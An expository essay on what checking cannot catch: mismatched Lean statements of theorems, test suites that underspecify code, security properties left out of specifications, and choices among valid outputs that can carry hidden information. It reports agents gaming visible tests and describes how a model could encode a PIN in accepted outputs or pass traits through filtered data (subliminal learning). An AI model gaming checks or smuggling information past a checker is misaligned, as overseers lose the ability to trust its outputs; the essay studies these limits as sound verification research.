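The tests that Xena recommends for AI-written Lean code come from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who puts them as four questions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them in roughly this form:

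1. Does the Lean statement say what the accompanying text says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

A computer can answer the last three questions, though sometimes it has to be a large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 GB. But to answer the first question, somebody has to read two statements and decide whether they mean the same thing.

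Buzzard gives an example that compiles without complaint:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, so nobody could prove this one by accident, but a generator asked to disprove it would succeed at once.

The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper claims. Roughly 38 of the OpenAI files do not state their paper's main theorem. One of them accompanies a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims the whole conjecture, but the Lean code proves only its Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers impressive. He notes that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, and he suspects it published before some of the formal versions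 were complete. A reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the whole conjecture.

Comparing statements gets much harder when the definitions are long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects involved. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement file imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked this formalization's definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family.

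He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a theorem that people already believe, though it sounds circular. If a faulty definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it also fits other groups, because such a definition would make the claim easier to prove.

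A small audit suggests that the first question is the one ordinary users get wrong. Artificial Wasteland, a website with 26 Lean files behind its "machine-checked" results, audited its own pages using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The newest release of Lean had also broken two files and changed the list of axioms printed for eight theorems, though the meaning of those theorems had not changed. The site has since fixed all of these problems.

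### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, and published a long paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean code is not a translation of the paper and so can't show that the paper is correct.

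They start with a faulty school-level proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. They gave this proof to ChatGPT and asked for a version in Lean. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the original proof would have been misled.

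Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the procedure, in which the AI revises its attempt until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in that loop tests whether the accepted proof still follows the original reasoning. If the original reasoning is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

They found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes code. In one, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. In the other, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the flow's speed. The Lean version also needs a measure of how fast the speed changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument.

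Neither mismatch threatens the theorem. Lean checked every step from the axioms to the final statement, and none of those steps relies on the paper's own lemmas. A weaker lemma does no harm if it is strong enough for the steps that follow, and Lean has confirmed that it is. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows "that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They object that people might believe the paper's intermediate results without refereeing them. That matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of its lemmas or learn from the argument, for whom the specification should have been "this paper's reasoning is valid". No one has checked that.

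They also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. Imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation,

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0,

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists and meaningless if it doesn't, so a faithful translator has to find out which. Polynomial equations can imitate computer programs, in the sense that for any program there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Asking whether some n has no solution therefore amounts to asking whether a program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can answer that for every program, even with the help of an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program stops on a given input. Definitions with more layers of "for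 every" and "there is" make the problem harder still, without limit.

Lean will not warn the translator. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, it has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the textbook's number doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

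The theorem rules out a translator that always reaches the right verdict. We can infer little from it about how often translators fail on ordinary papers, which usually show that the things they define exist. It also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell". Necula's compiler validator had a similar limit and was still useful. The default-value example seems to me more worrying than the theorem, because it needs no unusual mathematics and could occur in any paper.

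A larger gap lay in the prize question itself. The theorem in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository for the Lean code, concerns a fluid pushed by an external force. It establishes that for every positive viscosity, there is some combination of a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. Charles Fefferman's official prize statement from 2000 explicitly allows such a force. But according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force. Soon afterwards, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot settle that version. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the most important problem is still open.

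Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, answers that every fluid we know of is under some external force. Whoever is right, a more careful translation into Lean would have made no difference, because the formal statement matched the official text. For 26 years, it hardly mattered that the text allowed something few of its readers cared about.

### Easier versions of Erdős problems

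Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems in his papers, and he did not always state them carefully. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom has often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem himself.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean within hours. Buzzard's first reaction, in Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), was that someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. As with Navier–Stokes, the mistake was already in the English version, and Boris Alexeev,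 the Harmonic mathematician who ran the tool, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the wording on Bloom's site.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that on 4 January Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Barreto tried again, using GPT-5.2 Pro to produce an argument and Aristotle to translate it into Lean, and two days later he had a proof that resolved the problem.

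Formal statements that are accidentally easier than the intended problem make up a larger share of proved statements than of all statements, because provers settle them more often. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally easy and the rest are faithful, and that a prover settles 90% of the easy ones but only 1% of the faithful ones. It will produce 45 proofs of easy statements and about 10 of faithful ones, so more than four-fifths of the accepted proofs will be of statements that nobody intended, even though 95% of the statements were faithful. If a stronger prover settles half of the faithful statements and still 90% of the easy ones, that share falls to about 9%. A surprisingly quick proof of an old problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement, though a weaker one now than in 2025 because provers have improved.

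Benchmarks that let an AI either prove or disprove a statement are vulnerable to statements that are too strong as well as too weak, since one that is too strong may be easy to refute, as Buzzard's version of Fermat is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, took 50 of its statements from an open library of formal problems and had an AI write the other 18. One of its authors then compared each AI-written statement with the original problem.

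One famous question also had to be reworded for the benchmark. It asks how many colours the plane needs if no two points exactly one unit apart may share a colour, and the answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number. This fits the format and also closes a loophole, because "the smallest number of colours that works" is a true but uninformative answer to the original question.

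### Verified software and passing tests

Software specifications have to describe the program's surroundings as well as its task. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most came from false assumptions about the unverified software around the verified code, and some came from the specifications, but none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

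A recent case shows how much a short theorem can leave open. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. In words, it amounts to this:

For any data within the size limit, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

The theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, which is the property most users would name first. A "compressor" that copies its input unchanged also satisfies the theorem if the decompressor copies too, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can open. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is some evidence that it meets both requirements, though tests are a weaker kind of specification.

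A test suite specifies only what the program should do on the inputs it lists. Consider a program that reads one of 256 possible characters and answers yes or no. If 200 tests fix the answers for 200 characters, the other 56 are free, so

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶

different behaviours pass every test, and only one of them is what the user wanted.

Researchers learned this from programs that repair bugs automatically. One, GenProg, made small edits to faulty code until the tests passed, and its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs. Most of the other patches in effect deleted the feature that had failed. This required no intent to cheat, because deleting code is a short route to a passing test. Language models are far better at inferring what a programmer wants, but many of Vaid's agents still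 cheated to pass visible tests.

### When the generator also writes the specification

If the generator writes its own specification, the checker confirms only that two things the generator wrote agree. The output may still fail to meet anyone else's requirements, because for any output, the generator could write a specification that accepts it, such as "the output is whatever this program returns".

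An AI can write a wrong specification without bad intentions. Suppose it has to sort invoices by date and reads 03/04 as 4 March when the company means 3 April. It will probably make the same mistake in the specification and the program, and the proof will succeed. If the company's accountant had written the specification, the proof would have failed, and someone would have found the mistake.

Meta tried this at scale in spring 2026, with AI-written Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts the project among the year's milestones in automatic formalisation. Lean had accepted about 45,000 definitions and theorems, but Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean users found many that did not match the books. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could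 not find a single one without a fatal error. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry the AI had proved seemed to be exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

A second AI, like a second kernel, can still help if its mistakes differ from the first one's. For now, the more careful projects don't let the generator set its own target. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that is given a paper and a separate file of the statements it must prove. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. For Problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle write the proof but wrote the final statement by hand. Tao says this was "to guard against AI exploits", in a passage quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

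People can also test a specification before anyone uses it. For the sorting program, they could try to prove that every input has exactly one acceptable output. The first version fails this test because the empty list and 1, 2, 3 both pass for the same input. Joseph Myers similarly says, in the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that Rute (2025) started, that a new definition should come with enough proved facts to make people confident that it means what it should. An AI can write these proofs too, because a person only has to judge whether the facts are the expected ones.

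### Short, public statements

Defenders of checking can reply that reviewing a theorem's statement is easier than reviewing its proof. The statement is usually much shorter, and thousands of people can read it before anyone tries to prove it. Rute wants the Lean community to publish "challenge files", each containing the formal statement of an open problem and a gap for a prover to fill without changing the statement. The library that supplied *FrontierMath Erdős*, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), already does much of this. Once someone corrects a statement there, every later prover works from the corrected version.

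Definitions also improve with use. Hales reports that Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. If a Mathlib definition were wrong, someone who relied on it would probably find that an expected theorem could not be proved, or that an absurd one could. This gives Mathlib's definitions an advantage over a new one that an AI wrote for a single proof.

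The reply is strongest for famous problems. In Rute's thread, Elliot Glazer says that mathematicians have thoroughly scrutinised the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow answers that an arbitrary lemma in somebody's preprint is much harder, since an average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches, even if the author is honest and helpful. Formalising such lemmas is becoming normal. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Authors know what they meant, so they are well placed to spot a bad translation if they learn to read Lean statements.

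Shared libraries also spread mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. Strictly, the later theorems would still be true, but they would be about something other than what their names suggest. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but fear that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage. Hales describes a project that invites people to imagine the next trillion lines of formal mathematics, 400,000 times the size of Mathlib. Nobody would need to read the proofs, but if only one line in a thousand belonged to a definition or a main theorem, people would still have to compare a billion lines with what mathematicians meant.

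## Properties the specification does not mention

A program can meet the corrected specification for sorting, which requires the output to contain the same items as the input in sorted order, and still be too slow to be useful. For example, a program could try orderings of the input one by one until it finds one that is sorted. Twenty different numbers have 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second, sorting them could take 77 years.

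This specification leaves out how long the program may take. Unlike a misstated specification, it contains no mistake for a careful reader to find. Software specifications often leave out running time, memory use, what happens on illegal inputs, what the program reveals to people who shouldn't know it, and how hard the code is to read and change.

An input is legal if it meets the *precondition*, the condition under which the specification applies. D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015) show how illegal inputs can cause harm in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. Their example is a C function that reserves memory for n whole numbers, which typically take four bytes each. The function computes 4n and stops the program if the result is smaller than n. For a positive n, that can happen only if the product was too large to store. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the stored result would usually be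 4, enough room for only one number.

The C standard places no requirements on a program after such an overflow. A compiler may therefore assume that overflows never happen and delete the test. The new code behaves correctly on every input that the standard covers, but the test was meant to catch the inputs that cause an overflow.

### A password that stays in memory

D'Silva and colleagues also give an example in which every input is legal. This function, slightly simplified, reads a password and returns a *hash*, a scrambled version that is safer to store:

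```
char *getPWHash() {
    char pwd[64];
    char *hash = malloc(41);
    fgets(pwd, sizeof(pwd), stdin);   // read the password
    ...                               // compute its hash
    memset(pwd, 0, sizeof(pwd));      // overwrite the password
    return hash;
}
```

The programmer overwrites the password in `pwd` with zeros so that nobody can find it in memory later. But the function never reads `pwd` after that line, so the write has no effect on the result. Compiler writers call such a write a *dead store*. GCC deletes dead stores by default when optimisation is on.

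Researchers have proved that this optimisation is correct. In the C standard's model of a computer, a function's local variables stop existing when it returns, so the function returns the same hash with or without the write, and no later code can legally detect the difference. But in a real computer, the password stays in memory until something else overwrites it. An attacker can recover it if a bug elsewhere in the application lets them read stray memory.

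Whether two programs are equivalent depends on what an observer can see. Suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, while another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so they are equivalent to an observer who sees only y, but not to one who also sees x. Proofs about compilers usually assume an observer who sees only what the language defines, such as outputs and the values of variables, whereas a password thief also sees bytes that no longer belong to any variable.

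In one dispute over a deleted write, a GCC developer stressed that the compiler is meant to preserve only what the C standard defines. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveys the methods programmers have found to protect such writes. But D'Silva and colleagues report that developers often misuse one of the usual methods, the keyword `volatile`, and that compilers sometimes handle it incorrectly.

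### Constant-time code

A program can also leak a secret through its running time. Suppose it has to set r to a if a secret bit s is 1, and to b if s is 0. An `if` statement does this, but the two branches may take different amounts of time, and an attacker who measures the time can then work out s. Cryptographers prefer something like

r = s·a + (1 − s)·b,

which goes through the same steps either way. They call such code *constant-time*. The name is misleading, as Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, point out. The actual rule is that neither the path through the code nor the sequence of memory addresses it uses may depend on a secret.

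The formula and the `if` statement always give the same r, so a compiler can correctly replace the formula with the `if` statement. Compilers undo such protections in practice. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on the reference code for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack worked because the compiler Clang had undone the programmers' protection.

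The original correctness proof of CompCert, Leroy's verified compiler, doesn't rule this out. It shows that the compiled program ends and interacts with the outside world only in ways the source program could have. It doesn't compare their running times. It also doesn't cover programs that do something with no defined result, such as dividing by zero.

Barthe and colleagues added constant-time execution to CompCert's guarantees. They first had to change the compiler, because some of its 20 stages could break the property. According to Arranz Olmos and colleagues, these changes were mild and affected how the compiler chooses processor instructions and produces the final assembly code. Barthe and colleagues then extended the mathematical description of each intermediate language to include what a run could leak, and proved that every stage keeps constant-time code constant-time.

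CompCert's existing proof had taken 100,000 lines and six person-years. Barthe and colleagues reused as much of it as they could but still needed new proof methods. The old method follows a single run of the source program and shows that the compiled program matches it. Proving constant-time execution requires comparing two runs with different secrets.

### Requirements that involve several runs

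Some requirements apply to each run separately. A program never divides by zero if none of its runs does, and a single bad run is enough to refute the claim. Secrecy is different. Consider three programs that read a secret bit and print a public one:

| Program | Prints if the secret is 0 | Prints if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Suppose program A always prints 0, program B always prints 1, and program C prints a secret input bit. Only C reveals the secret, but its run on 0 is identical to A's, and its run on 1 is identical to B's. A checker that judges each run separately and accepts all the runs of A and B must therefore accept both runs of C, even if it tests every possible input.

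Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a program has it if every one of the program's runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a program has it if the set of all the program's runs is one of those sets. A limit on average response time is another example, because one slow response doesn't show whether the average is too high. A checker can verify a hyperproperty, but it has to compare runs or analyse the program as a whole.

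*Noninterference* is a hyperproperty that requires secret inputs to have no effect on public outputs. Let P(l, h) be the public output of a program with public input l and secret input h. If the program involves no randomness, noninterference requires

P(l, h₁) = P(l, h₂) for every l, h₁ and h₂.

This definition doesn't settle what to do about runs that never end. A common version requires the two outputs to match only when both runs finish. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, show how much this can let through:

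```
for i = 0 to max:
    print i
    if i = secret: loop forever
```

A program can print the numbers from 0 up to a secret number and then run forever without printing anything more. If the secret is 3, it prints 0, 1, 2 and 3, so anyone watching can read off the secret. The common version of the no-leak property compares only runs that finish, so this program satisfies it. Askarov and colleagues define a better version for programs that print as they run, in which each new output may reveal only that the program is still producing output. The program satisfies that version too, because an observer already knows what the next number will be if there is one. Established tools for detecting leaks accepted programs of this kind.

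Askarov and colleagues also prove that a program meeting their version cannot reliably leak a secret much faster than this slow counting does. The counting would reveal a four-digit PIN after at most 10,000 numbers. A random 128-bit key could take 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers, or about 10²² years at a billion a second. Their version therefore protects strong keys but not PINs. A stricter version also counts what an observer learns when the program stops responding. It rejects this program, but checking it requires either proving that loops end, which is difficult, or banning loops that depend on secrets.

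It is therefore not enough to know that someone has proved "noninterference". Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined 11 formally verified systems in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* and found four kinds of definition. Under one kind, a process cannot infer what other processes have done. Another, which seL4's developers proved for their kernel, protects the data that processes hold but need not hide that a process has asked for more memory. A program can also leak a secret by using it to make a choice that the specification leaves open, a problem known as the refinement paradox.

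### AI-written code that passes its tests

Most programmers check AI-written code with tests rather than proofs, and the usual tests cover only what the program should do. Several studies have measured what these tests miss.

In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), language models had to write the server side of small web applications. The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. After the functional tests, the researchers ran attacks written by security experts and searched the stored data for exposed passwords. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 60% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The true share of insecure programs may be higher, because a program that withstood these attacks may have other vulnerabilities.

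Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks, from real security mistakes. For each task, they found a change that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the whole feature that contained the vulnerability. An AI agent then had to write the feature again. The project's older tests checked whether the new code worked, and the tests that came with the fix, revised where necessary, checked whether it was secure.

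In one task, the agent had to rewrite the password check in Django, a web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does extra computation that the answer doesn't require, so that the response takes about as long as it would for an account that doesn't exist. The agent's version gave the right answer but returned immediately, so an attacker could use the difference in time to find out which usernames exist.

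The security company Endor Labs runs newer models on these tasks. The results appear in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and in two September 2026 posts by Compagna, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

| Model and agent software | Source | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
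| GPT-5.5, Cursor | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Compagna, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Compagna, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because Endor Labs leaves out some tasks whose tests it considers too strict and doesn't count solutions that a model remembered from its training data. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports an uncertainty of 2 to 3 percentage points in its scores. The improvement is much larger than that, but more than half of the best model's working solutions were still insecure. A human programmer had made a security mistake in every one of these features, so these results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, and the rate of insecure solutions is probably lower on ordinary features.

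The kind of vulnerability also depended on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 handled cryptography better, while Gemini 3 Pro handled access control better. Someone who ran only the functional tests could not tell which of these weaknesses the code had.

Readability and ease of change are harder to measure, so METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) relied on expert judgement. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted and 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who had written each one. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

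Maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The study covers models released up to September 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The result for human patches may hold for longer. If maintainers reject about a third of the patches their own projects once accepted, there may be no settled standard of good code to write into a specification.

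### Adding the missing properties

Defenders of checking can reply that people can add a missing property to the specification once someone names it. A specification for sorting could allow at most 10·n·log₂ n comparisons, or about 860 for 20 numbers, which would exclude the program that tries every ordering. Barthe and colleagues did the same for constant-time execution, with a much harder proof. A specification can even cover good style to some extent. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, for which more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and criteria for acceptable patches.

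Telling the generator about a property takes less work than checking for it, but is less effective. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of vulnerability to avoid in each task, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Training may help more. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that training a model to plan and test for security raised this share by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes. The gains extended to kinds of vulnerability absent from the training. They are useful, but they come from changing the generator, and checking the output was supposed to work without regard to how the generator works.

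If the check included the SusVibes security tests, it would reject every insecure solution they detect. But those tests exist only because someone had already found and fixed the vulnerabilities. For a new feature, someone would have to anticipate a vulnerability before they could write a test for it.

Some properties are also much harder to check than ordinary correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that checking whether a compiler has removed dead stores correctly takes polynomial time, which is usually practical, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether the removal has created a new leak. Even for programs with a limited number of states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (Deng and Namjoshi, 2018) applies this result to translation validation, where it limits any attempt to check each compiled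 program for new leaks. Deng and Namjoshi offer a fast, approximate method of removing dead stores that never adds a leak but may keep some writes it could safely have removed. They also found that several other optimisations are secure whenever they are correct.

The list of properties has also grown as people have discovered new attacks. Arranz Olmos and colleagues write that constant-time execution is "no longer the golden standard" for cryptographic code, because of Spectre attacks. Modern processors save time by guessing which branch a program will take and executing it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, which an attacker can detect by timing. By influencing the guesses, an attacker can make a constant-time program leak its secrets.

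Programmers can add instructions that hide sensitive values after the processor guesses wrong. But the C standard's model of the processor doesn't include guessing, so these instructions seem to do nothing, and GCC deletes them just as it deletes the write that erases the password. Arranz Olmos and colleagues found a secure program that GCC makes insecure even with optimisation turned off. They also proved that nine compiler stages, modelled on those of a compiler for cryptographic code, preserve security against the most basic Spectre attack, but security against other attacks would need further proofs.

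A specification could avoid all such omissions only by assuming an observer who sees everything about the machine, including its timing, power use and leftover memory. But then almost any optimisation would count as an error, since making a program faster changes its timing. So people must decide which differences matter, and they can overlook one that an attacker later finds. The problem is much smaller for someone who only wants to know whether a fixed theorem is true, since the proof has no secrets to leak and does not need to be elegant.

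## Choosing among many outputs that all meet the specification

Even a specification that covers speed and secrecy usually accepts more than one output. Suppose a user asks a network for a prime number between 1000 and 1100. There are 16, from 1009 to 1097, and a sound checker accepts any of them. The request omits nothing the user cares about, because any of these primes will do, but the generator still determines which one the user gets.

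Information theory measures the size of such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among k outputs can carry up to

log₂ k bits,

so the 16 primes leave 4 bits. That is enough for a decimal digit. Suppose the network has seen a customer's PIN, 7305, and uses the first ten primes in the range to stand for the digits 0 to 9. When the user asks for four primes, it returns 1049, 1021, 1009 and 1033. The checker correctly accepts all four, and anyone who knows the code can read the PIN. The formula gives only a maximum, since a network that always answers 1009 reveals nothing.

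A question with only one right answer can still have several valid witnesses. A bipartite graph, for example, can have more than one colouring that proves it is bipartite. If the graph consists of 20 separate pieces, the network can swap red and blue in any piece and the colouring stays valid. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, valid colourings, so the network's choice among them can carry 20 bits. Independent choices multiply the number of valid outputs, so their bits add. A program with 1,000 places where either of two forms would pass can carry 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit keys.

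### The refinement paradox

Security researchers found this problem in ordinary software long before neural networks wrote code. In the following example, h is a secret bit and v is a public bit.

```
Specification:     set v to 0 or 1
Implementation:    set v to h
```

An implementation *refines* a specification if it does only what the specification allows. Specifications often leave choices open on purpose so that a programmer can settle them later. Suppose a specification allows v to be either 0 or 1, and an implementation copies a secret bit h into v. Every run meets the specification, but anyone who sees v learns h.

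McIver and Morgan's *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* shows that if the specification allows any value from a set L, and the secret comes from a set H, the choice of value can reveal up to the smaller of log₂ |L| and log₂ |H| bits of the secret. Choosing one prime from the list could therefore reveal at most 4 bits of a long key.

The computer scientist Bill Roscoe blamed the specification. He said it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave as though it were insecure. Roscoe (1995) argued that whatever a low-security user can see should be deterministic, which leaves no choice for a secret to influence. This rule allows "set v to 0" but excludes "set v to 0 or 1". According to Lowe (2004), Roscoe distinguished an outsider who spies on a system from a "mole" inside it who passes out information, perhaps by a code agreed in advance. Under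 this distinction, the network that hid a PIN in four primes would be a mole.

Roscoe's rule also forbids harmless choices. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* keeps the choices and changes the definition of refinement instead. It tracks the *shadow* of h, which is the set of values that h could still have, as far as an observer can tell from reading the program and watching v.

Suppose the observer knows only that h is 0 or 1. After "set v to 0 or 1", the shadow is still {0, 1}, because v does not depend on h. After "set v to h", an observer who sees a 1 knows that h is 1, so the shadow shrinks to {1}. Under Morgan's definition, an implementation may not leave the observer with a smaller shadow than the specification would. This rules out "set v to h" as a refinement but still allows "set v to 0". The method also rejects a program that sets v to h and then overwrites it with 0, since the observer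 may have seen the first value.

Checking the implementation works for programs that people or tools can read, including programs a neural network has written. But when the network itself picks a prime, the implementation is the network, and nobody can tell from billions of weights whether the pick depended on the PIN. It is safer to withhold the PIN from the network, which stops it from leaking a customer's secrets, though its choices can still reflect its own dispositions.

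### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that choices of this kind can pass a preference from one network to another, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in five steps:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives an instruction that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
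2. The teacher continues number sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers collect 10,000 that pass.
4. A second copy, the student, trains on these sequences without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

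When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% when training and testing both used the model's standard opening instruction. With an opening that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. Every sequence obeyed the filter's rule, "three-digit numbers only". But each three-digit number is a choice among nearly a thousand, which can carry almost 10 bits of information, and the teacher's choices differed slightly from those of a model with no preference for wolves.

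Such differences add up over many outputs. Suppose loving wolves raises the teacher's chance of writing an even number from 50% to 51%. Among 100 numbers, the one extra even number would be impossible to notice, because chance alone typically moves the count by about 5. Among 100,000 numbers, there would be about 1,000 extra even ones, and chance would typically move the count by only about 160. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives much the same explanation, that each example correlates only weakly with the trait but thousands of them push the student's training in the same direction.

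Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They replaced every number in the teacher's continuations with a random one, keeping each number about as common as before. This destroyed any pattern linking one number to the next. In Pythia, a family of small models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, but in another family, OLMo, only 5% to 36% did.

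That still doesn't explain why a student that learns to write certain numbers should start to like wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. As the student learns to imitate the numbers, its own activity shifts in nearly the same direction, and in that model the shift also affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

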